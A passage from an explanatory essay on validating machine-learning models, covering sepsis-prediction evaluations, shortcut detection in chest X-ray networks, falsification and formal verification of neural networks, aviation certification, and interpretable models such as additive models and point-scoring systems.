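| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Only 5% of its alerts were correct, about the same share as if staff had picked patients at random.

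The AUROC might have fallen even if the hypothesis were false, because cutting off the data at the first order also leaves an earlier and thinner record, perhaps from when the patient was less ill. At the first sign of treatment, the typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It used no orders from clinicians, so it served roughly as a negative control. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

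The AUROC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and by 0.09 for the comparison model, so earlier and sparser data may explain more than half of Epic's drop. The remaining 0.06 supports the hypothesis, but only roughly, because the models also differed in other ways. Excluding scores after a blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding those after an order for fluids reduced it only to 0.61. This also fits the hypothesis, since doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. But doctors ordered fluids less often and later, so the fluids cutoff removed less data, which may also help explain the smaller drop.

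In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The stored scores cannot prove this, but they do refute the claim that matters most to a hospital, that the model picked out Michigan's sepsis patients before staff had begun to act. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which using the model did not get antibiotics to sepsis patients any sooner.

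Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the version that Epic released in 2022, and its review of the evidence lists the 2024 study among several that found poor ranking and calibration.

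The new version combines many small decision trees, so it is more complex than the original. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past data. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the original at every site. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The original had failed this test, even though it is simpler. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

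The test was less severe than these figures suggest, because the definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis doctors never recognised or treated could not count as cases, so the study could not measure how well the model finds such patients. The model's alerts were also live, so some may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards a sepsis label. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They also had to exclude many patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before standard blood count results were available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases.

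A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its predictions are scored. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. But a doctor who receives an alert doesn't know whether sepsis will begin within eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

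The first method doesn't count false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. It also produces higher scores because most other patients have short stays, which leave less time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues' results for individual predictions were better, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Their hospitals had adjusted the model to local data, whereas the Boston hospitals used the standard version. Even so, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives.

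### Editing the input

To check a suspected shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues took one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the markers that label the left or right side. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one.

Pasting anything into an X-ray could affect the prediction, for example by leaving a visible edge. The researchers therefore also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. This is strong evidence that the markers affected these two predictions, but it does not show how often markers determined the diagnosis in other patients.

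Generated images can reveal shortcuts that a tester hadn't thought of. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the reverse. One part of the network altered the images while another learned to distinguish them from real ones. Converting an altered image back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. A physician can compare the two versions and judge which differences are medically relevant. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

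The COVID-19 networks usually misclassified the altered images. DeGrave argues in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* that the networks must therefore have been using the features that changed. They must have used at least some of them, but each image changed in several ways at once, so a reversed prediction does not show which change was responsible. The generator learned the differences between the image collections, and a particular COVID-19 network might ignore some of those differences. Heat maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a prediction, can help researchers choose a more precise edit. After such maps highlighted the shoulders, the researchers moved the shoulders in one negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

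A simple edit to the test data can change more than the tester intends. D'Amour and colleagues studied 15 networks that predicted acute kidney injury from the records of American veterans. They tested whether the networks relied on hospital routine, such as when staff ordered blood tests, instead of the patient's condition. They shifted the recorded times and removed tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' performance fell and became more variable. But kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted tests contained information about the patient's health. A network that relied only on the patient's condition might therefore have changed its forecasts too.

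The comparison between networks is more informative, because all of them received the same edits. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and the edits mostly changed different decisions in each. How much a network relied on the edited features therefore depended partly on chance in training. In a preliminary experiment, a network without the time of day as an input did just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that developers could remove this possible shortcut without losing accuracy.

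Text sometimes makes it easier to change one detail and leave the rest alone. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. They had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. On the ordinary test, every copy's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the copies differed in how closely their ratings followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation between that share and how much more similar a copy rated the "woman" sentence than the "man" sentence ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A copy could evidently score well without relying strongly on gender stereotypes.

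A targeted edit can test only a feature that someone already suspects. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without an error in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images themselves to discover that the emergency department used a different brand of scanner and stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

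## Searching for counterexamples and proving their absence

Zech and colleagues found the reversed X-rays by eye, but engineers who build cars and aircraft can have a computer search for failures. In this method, which they call falsification, the computer runs the system through simulated situations until one makes it fail. This meets Popper's demand literally, because someone has to write down in advance exactly what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up, in which a search program called the adversary chooses disturbances such as another driver's braking or a sensor error. The adversary needs only the result of each run, so it can test a black box.

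### Giving each run a margin

Engineers usually write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. For a car that is following another, it might be:

always (gap ≥ 5 metres)

A single run in which the gap shrinks to 4 metres refutes the requirement that the car always keep a gap of more than 4 metres. The requirement that the car eventually stop can be refuted only if it has a deadline, because otherwise the car might still stop after the run ends, however long the run is.

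Each run also gets a margin, which researchers call its robustness. Here the margin is the smallest gap during the run minus 5 metres, so a negative margin means the system broke the requirement. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 40 metres apart, when the front car brakes steadily to a stop. The car behind, which the system controls, reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The search varies how hard the front car brakes.

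| Front car's braking | Smallest gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 34 m | 29 m |
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 10 m |
| 7 m/s² | 7.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 2.0 m | −3.0 m |

In the last run, the front car stops within 39 metres and the car behind needs 77, which leaves only 2 metres of the gap. If the search recorded only passes and failures, the first three runs would give no clue about where to look next. The margins show that harder braking brings the system closer to failure. A few more runs would put the limit at about 7.4 m/s².

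Engineers could try every value if they had only one number to choose. But if the front driver can either brake or not brake in each tenth of a second for ten seconds, there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, and random guessing is very unlikely to find a failure when few of them cause one.

The margin can also be a poor guide for the search. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The margin at any moment is the larger of the amounts by which the two separations exceed these limits. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the excesses are 2,500 and 50 feet, so the margin is 2,500 feet. Bringing the aircraft closer in height would not change the margin, so the search could not use it to detect that height matters. Researchers deal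 with this by rescaling the quantities or working on one at a time.

### Finding likely failures

Corso and colleagues describe three families of search method. Optimisation treats the whole sequence of disturbances as a list of numbers, changes some of them and keeps the changes that lower the margin. Path planning builds sequences step by step, branching from situations that earlier runs reached. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary by trial and error to pick the next disturbance based on the current situation.

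A search that only tries to lower the margin may find a failure that will never happen in practice. Suppose the front car brakes dangerously hard in 1 run in 10,000. The gap also closes if the radar misses ten readings in a row, but if each reading has an independent 1% chance of being missed, the probability of ten straight misses is 10⁻²⁰. Both are counterexamples, but only the hard braking is worth investigating.

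Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. The adversary chooses disturbances one at a time, often using reinforcement learning, and tries to maximise this score:

sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if the run ends without a failure

The penalty grows the further the run was from a failure, which steers early attempts towards failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is also the most probable. With base-10 logarithms, the hard braking scores −4 and the radar fault −20.

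*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. Engineers who correct the response to hard braking may still miss a different failure on bends. They also don't know how often the system will fail. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both falsification and how to estimate failure probabilities.

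### Turning failures into a probability

Suppose the simulation now includes varying sensor delays, so that hard braking causes a failure only one time in five. Hard braking still occurs in 1 run in 10,000, so the failure probability is 1 in 50,000. Engineers sampling runs at random would need about 5 million to see 100 failures.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the formula:

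estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of p/q

Here n is the number of runs, p is the probability of a run in the real world and q is its probability in the simulation. If the front car brakes hard with probability 0.0001 in the real world but in half of 1,000 simulated runs, about 100 of the simulated runs fail. Each failure has a weight of p/q = 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000. Simulating hard braking at its real-world rate would take about 5 million runs to produce as many failures.

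The method can be badly wrong if too few simulated runs cover one of the ways the system can fail. Suppose the system also fails in 1 in 5,000 runs with gentle braking. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 gentle runs would fail this way, and the estimate would then stay at 2 in 100,000, although the true probability is 22 in 100,000. If one gentle run did fail, it would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to 202 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on knowing p. If real drivers brake this hard ten times as often as the engineers assume, the estimate for hard braking is ten times too low.

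### What an unsuccessful search proves

The zero-failure bound applies to trials that represent normal use, but a search tries inputs chosen to expose failures, so a million attempts without a failure do not imply a failure rate below 3 in a million. By Mayo's standard, finding no failure supports the system only if the search would probably have found one had it existed.

One way to test a search for counterexamples is to plant some and count how many it finds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a benchmark of two networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. One simple tool, which repeatedly nudges the input in the most promising direction, found none of them. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Its developers had designed the benchmark, but an independent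 tool found 39. Anyone relying on the simple search would have missed dozens of requirements that the networks break.

### Proving a requirement with Reluplex

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including those that no search would try, but it needs access to the network's weights. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

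Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five options: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the option with the lowest score. An earlier approach to certification had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a network could still give a wrong answer for an input between any two that were simulated.

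The networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Both cases are linear. Once a verifier has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard algebra can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. Consider a network with two units and one input x between 0 and 2:

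y = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. The first unit's total is never negative, so only the second needs to be split into cases. If x is at most 1, the second unit gives zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, y = 2 − x, which is less than 1. Together, these two cases prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, x = 0.95 would be a counterexample.

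An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, even if some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and then repairs those units. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The method will still be too slow for some networks, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is always fast.

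Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these seven:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Refuted for 35, proved for 1 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
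| Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The other three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them all. The last refutation in the table revealed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row revealed a problem with the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided this was acceptable.

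### What current tools can prove

Reluplex needed about 110 hours for the first property in the table. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The best tools now calculate bounds on what a network can output and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

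| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Appropriate advice in a given region | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after slight changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 to each pixel value | 123 of 200 |

In 2020, Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large to verify. The results for VGG-16 show that size alone no longer rules out verification. A slight change to an image leaves most ReLUs in the same case, so few need splitting. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain operations that do not break into two linear pieces. The difficulty also depends on the range of inputs. One network, trained to be easier to verify, classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs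 correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that slight changes would not alter the label.

Verification tools can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks. The organisers could mark a reported proof wrong only if someone produced a counterexample, and the task designers had already removed nearly all the images for which they could find one. A tool that answered "proved" every time would have earned the same perfect score. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

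Rounding also causes problems, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Reluplex itself rounded numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers. In 50 competition tasks on adaptive cruise control, one tool proved 34 requirements while two others each refuted 17, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one task. None lost points for this, because the rules accept a counterexample that breaks the requirement only within a small rounding tolerance but do not treat it as grounds for rejecting another tool's proof.

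### Requirements that are hard to write down

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies pixel values, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore start from an image whose label they know and prove that small changes to it won't alter the network's output. Such a proof does not cover other photographs of pedestrians. The changes are often tiny. In the vision transformer tasks, each pixel value could move by one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Another set of tasks allowed camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

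Another approach connects the network to an image generator. In one set of competition tasks, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator draws the scene, and a second network must estimate the distance correctly. This requirement is easy to write as a formula, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of 21 tasks and refuted it in 12. But the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, and a real camera will produce others.

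Falsification depends on a simulator in the same way. In the car example, the system has a margin of 10 metres when the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the real car behind can brake at only 5 m/s² on a worn road surface, the gap shrinks to 4.6 metres and the system breaks the requirement. Engineers can check a simulated failure on a test track, but falsification cannot find a failure that the simulator is unable to produce.

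A proof also covers only the stated property. The third property in the ACAS Xu table applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. At that speed, they cross this range in about 0.15 seconds and would meet less than a second later. A strong turn begun at 1,800 feet would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet before they met. The proof rules out one bad answer in those conditions, but it doesn't show that the system prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that aircraft following the advice stay apart.

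### What aviation authorities ask for

Makers of conventional avionics software show that their tests have exercised every part of the program. Such coverage is little evidence of thorough testing for a neural network, because any input exercises all its units to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how European and American regulators are responding.

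The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that these cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each part of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects applicants to define the system's purpose and operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases, and monitor it after deployment. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on draft guidance that extends the framework to advanced automation, where a person may be supervising remotely or not present at all.

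Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also asked in its earlier guidance for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data. Such limits normally depend on the new data coming from the same conditions as the old, so they support the accuracy claim but not the transfer claim. EASA initially intends to exclude learned components from the two most demanding levels of assurance, which keeps them out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic, where the one-in-a-billion limit applies.

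Regulators are exploring formal proofs as part of this evidence. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. The project found that formal methods could help check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Collins also supplied three networks for estimating component life to the verification competition, where seven tools solved all 62 tasks, proving 45 requirements and refuting 17.

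The US Federal Aviation Administration starts from individual applications. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins's initial submission described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The company chose this function for its low criticality, since the pilot makes the decision. The first approvals will be for models that stop learning before they enter service.

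Manufacturers and regulators are also writing a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems. In August 2025, the two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

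## Models simple enough to read

A search or a proof can test only the requirements that someone has written down. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that the project also tried a method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

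The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, the networks might rate pregnancy as protective. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

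### Additive models

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Training determines the shape of each curve. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line.

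A clinician can check a prediction by hand. The baseline is −2.197, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other terms sum to zero, the total is −0.847, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 30%. Without the fever, the risk would be 14%.

Asthma has its own graph, which shows a lower risk for patients who have it, so a doctor reading the graphs can see the problem. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing.

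Making the model readable did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The table shows the model's AUROC on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
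| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the additive models also roughly matched those networks.

No score on these data would have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so those with asthma died less often in both groups, and a model without this pattern would probably have scored slightly worse. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the model was good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

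An expert can fix this in a minute by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the data contain almost no information about how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, so the expert has to set the new risk value from medical knowledge, and the redrawn graph would do worse in a test on the old data. Deleting one graph may also not be enough, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features that could carry part of the same pattern.

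### Point-scoring systems

A scoring system is simpler still. It assigns a few whole-number points for facts about a person, and a table converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-item example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add one point, and a longer arrest record adds another. A prior arrest under a local ordinance adds one point, as does being aged 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older at release subtracts one.

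| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, has 3 points and a risk of 88.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record has 1 point and a risk of 50%. Anyone can see how much of the difference is due to age and argue about whether it should be.

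Doctors have long made such systems by hand, but an algorithm chose the items and points in this one. It searched for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of items used

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the designer will accept to have one item fewer. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the search very hard, although recent algorithms can solve problems with a moderate number of features in minutes.

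### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses models like these to argue against the common practice of deploying a black box and explaining it afterwards. Her argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation. If it matched the black box on every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which those are.
2. An explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well may still use different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, with a linear model that included race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with it.
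3. A readable model has neither problem, because its explanation is the calculation itself, and an equally accurate readable model often exists.
4. When the stakes are high, people should therefore use the readable model.

She adds that readable models have practical advantages. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could read the formula would know to allow for that separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using only age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

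Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She concedes that the ban could drive companies away if governments applied it too widely, because a company cannot easily charge for a formula that fits on an index card. The ban also doesn't specify how close the models' performance must be to count as equal, or which test should measure it.

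People who prefer trials to explanations could accept the first two steps and still reject the fourth, since a trial can measure a model's effect even if nobody can read the model. The third step is an empirical claim, and it has become harder to defend since 2018.

### Why an accurate readable model often exists

Rudin's reason for expecting readable models to do well is that data rarely single out one best model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose error on the training data is within a margin θ of the lowest achievable:

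error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. If the best model errs on 20% of cases and the allowed margin, θ, is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 21%. When the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though Semenova and colleagues can prove this only under assumptions about how well simple models approximate complex ones. They suggest running very different algorithms on the same dataset. If all of them score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and worth searching for a readable model.

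Noise helps to explain why the set of equally accurate models is often large in medicine, lending and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger sets, partly because of how analysts train models on them. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that no record contains, so there are few extra patterns for a complex model to find. D'Amour and colleagues warn about this underspecification, but it also lets experts choose a model that is better in other ways.

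### Evidence on tabular data

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single small decision tree reaches about 72% accuracy on these data, comparable to the best black boxes. Rudin also found little difference between algorithms, at most 1%, when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

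Larger comparisons are less favourable to additive models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public leaderboard that tests methods on 51 real datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the autumn 2026 standings, in which the best additive model is rated 1,254. LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, is rated 1,411, which implies that it would beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, is a large neural network trained in advance on many other tables. Its rating of 1,957 implies that it would beat the additive model on about 98%.

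Elo ratings record how often a method wins, but not by how much. How far readable models fall behind black boxes varies greatly from one dataset to another. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.78 out of 1 on one dataset, where boosted trees scored 0.82, but only 0.36 on another, where boosted trees scored 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on the second dataset, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong kind of readable model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do badly when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

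Choosing a readable model in advance is also hard. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short formulas were usually best for predicting a number. For yes-or-no outcomes, which are what most predictions in medicine and bail concern, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not indicate which method would do best on it.

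Rudin's claim that accurate readable models *often* exist therefore still holds, but a hospital cannot assume that one exists for its own problem. Her weaker mandate fits this evidence better than the strong one, because it would require the developer to measure the gap in accuracy. The leaderboard also measures only accuracy, on test cases drawn at random from the same data as the training cases. A readable model that scores 0.017 lower there could outperform the black-box model at another hospital if someone has removed the readable model's shortcuts.

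### Images and text

A radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel, so a readable image model needs larger parts. Rudin describes prototype networks, which learn typical fragments of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network compares its parts with these fragments and adds up weighted similarities. The fragments it displays actually determine the answer, and Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that neural networks for images have Rashomon sets too. But a prototype network also learns its own measure of similarity, which nobody can read. A viewer can see that it matched two throats, but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

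Developers can turn text into named features and fit a readable model to them. Rudin's data on the New York grid included free-text repair tickets, and the readmission data of Caruana and colleagues included summaries of doctors' notes. Only the model fitted to the features is readable. If a language model decides whether a note mentions chest pain, that step is still a black box, although people can check its answers against the notes.

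### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model applies the same idea to images. One network takes an X-ray and scores a short list of concepts that doctors have named, such as cloudy lungs or fluid around the lung. A second, simple model predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Developers need training images on which experts have marked each concept.

The design lets an expert correct an intermediate judgement. If the network gives cloudy lungs a score of 0.9 and the radiologist sees that a skin fold caused the shadow, she can set the score to 0, and the second model recalculates the diagnosis. The design also makes the reasons claim easier to test, because a tester can change one concept's score and check whether the diagnosis changes in line with medical knowledge.

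This works only if each score contains only information about its concept. When developers train both parts together to get the diagnosis right, the first network can pass other information through the exact values of its scores, a problem called leakage. Suppose X-rays with clear lungs score 0.1 if they come from a hospital with little pneumonia and 0.2 if they come from one with a lot. Both scores seem to mean "probably not cloudy". But if the second model multiplies the score by 20 when it calculates the log-odds, the difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 7. The model has then used the hospital as a shortcut, as Zech's networks did, although it appears to rely on the lungs.

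Leakage also undermines corrections. A radiologist who changes 0.2 to 0 removes the clue about the hospital, so a correct edit could make the diagnosis less accurate on the original test data. If the two parts are trained separately, the first is no longer trained to put extra information in the scores, but they may still contain some. Rounding each score to yes or no before passing it on removes most of this information. Accuracy then falls if the list of concepts omits something the diagnosis needs, so developers may be tempted to allow leakage. One way to test for leakage is to check whether the scores still predict the hospital or the diagnosis for images that experts agree show clear lungs.

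### What reading can miss

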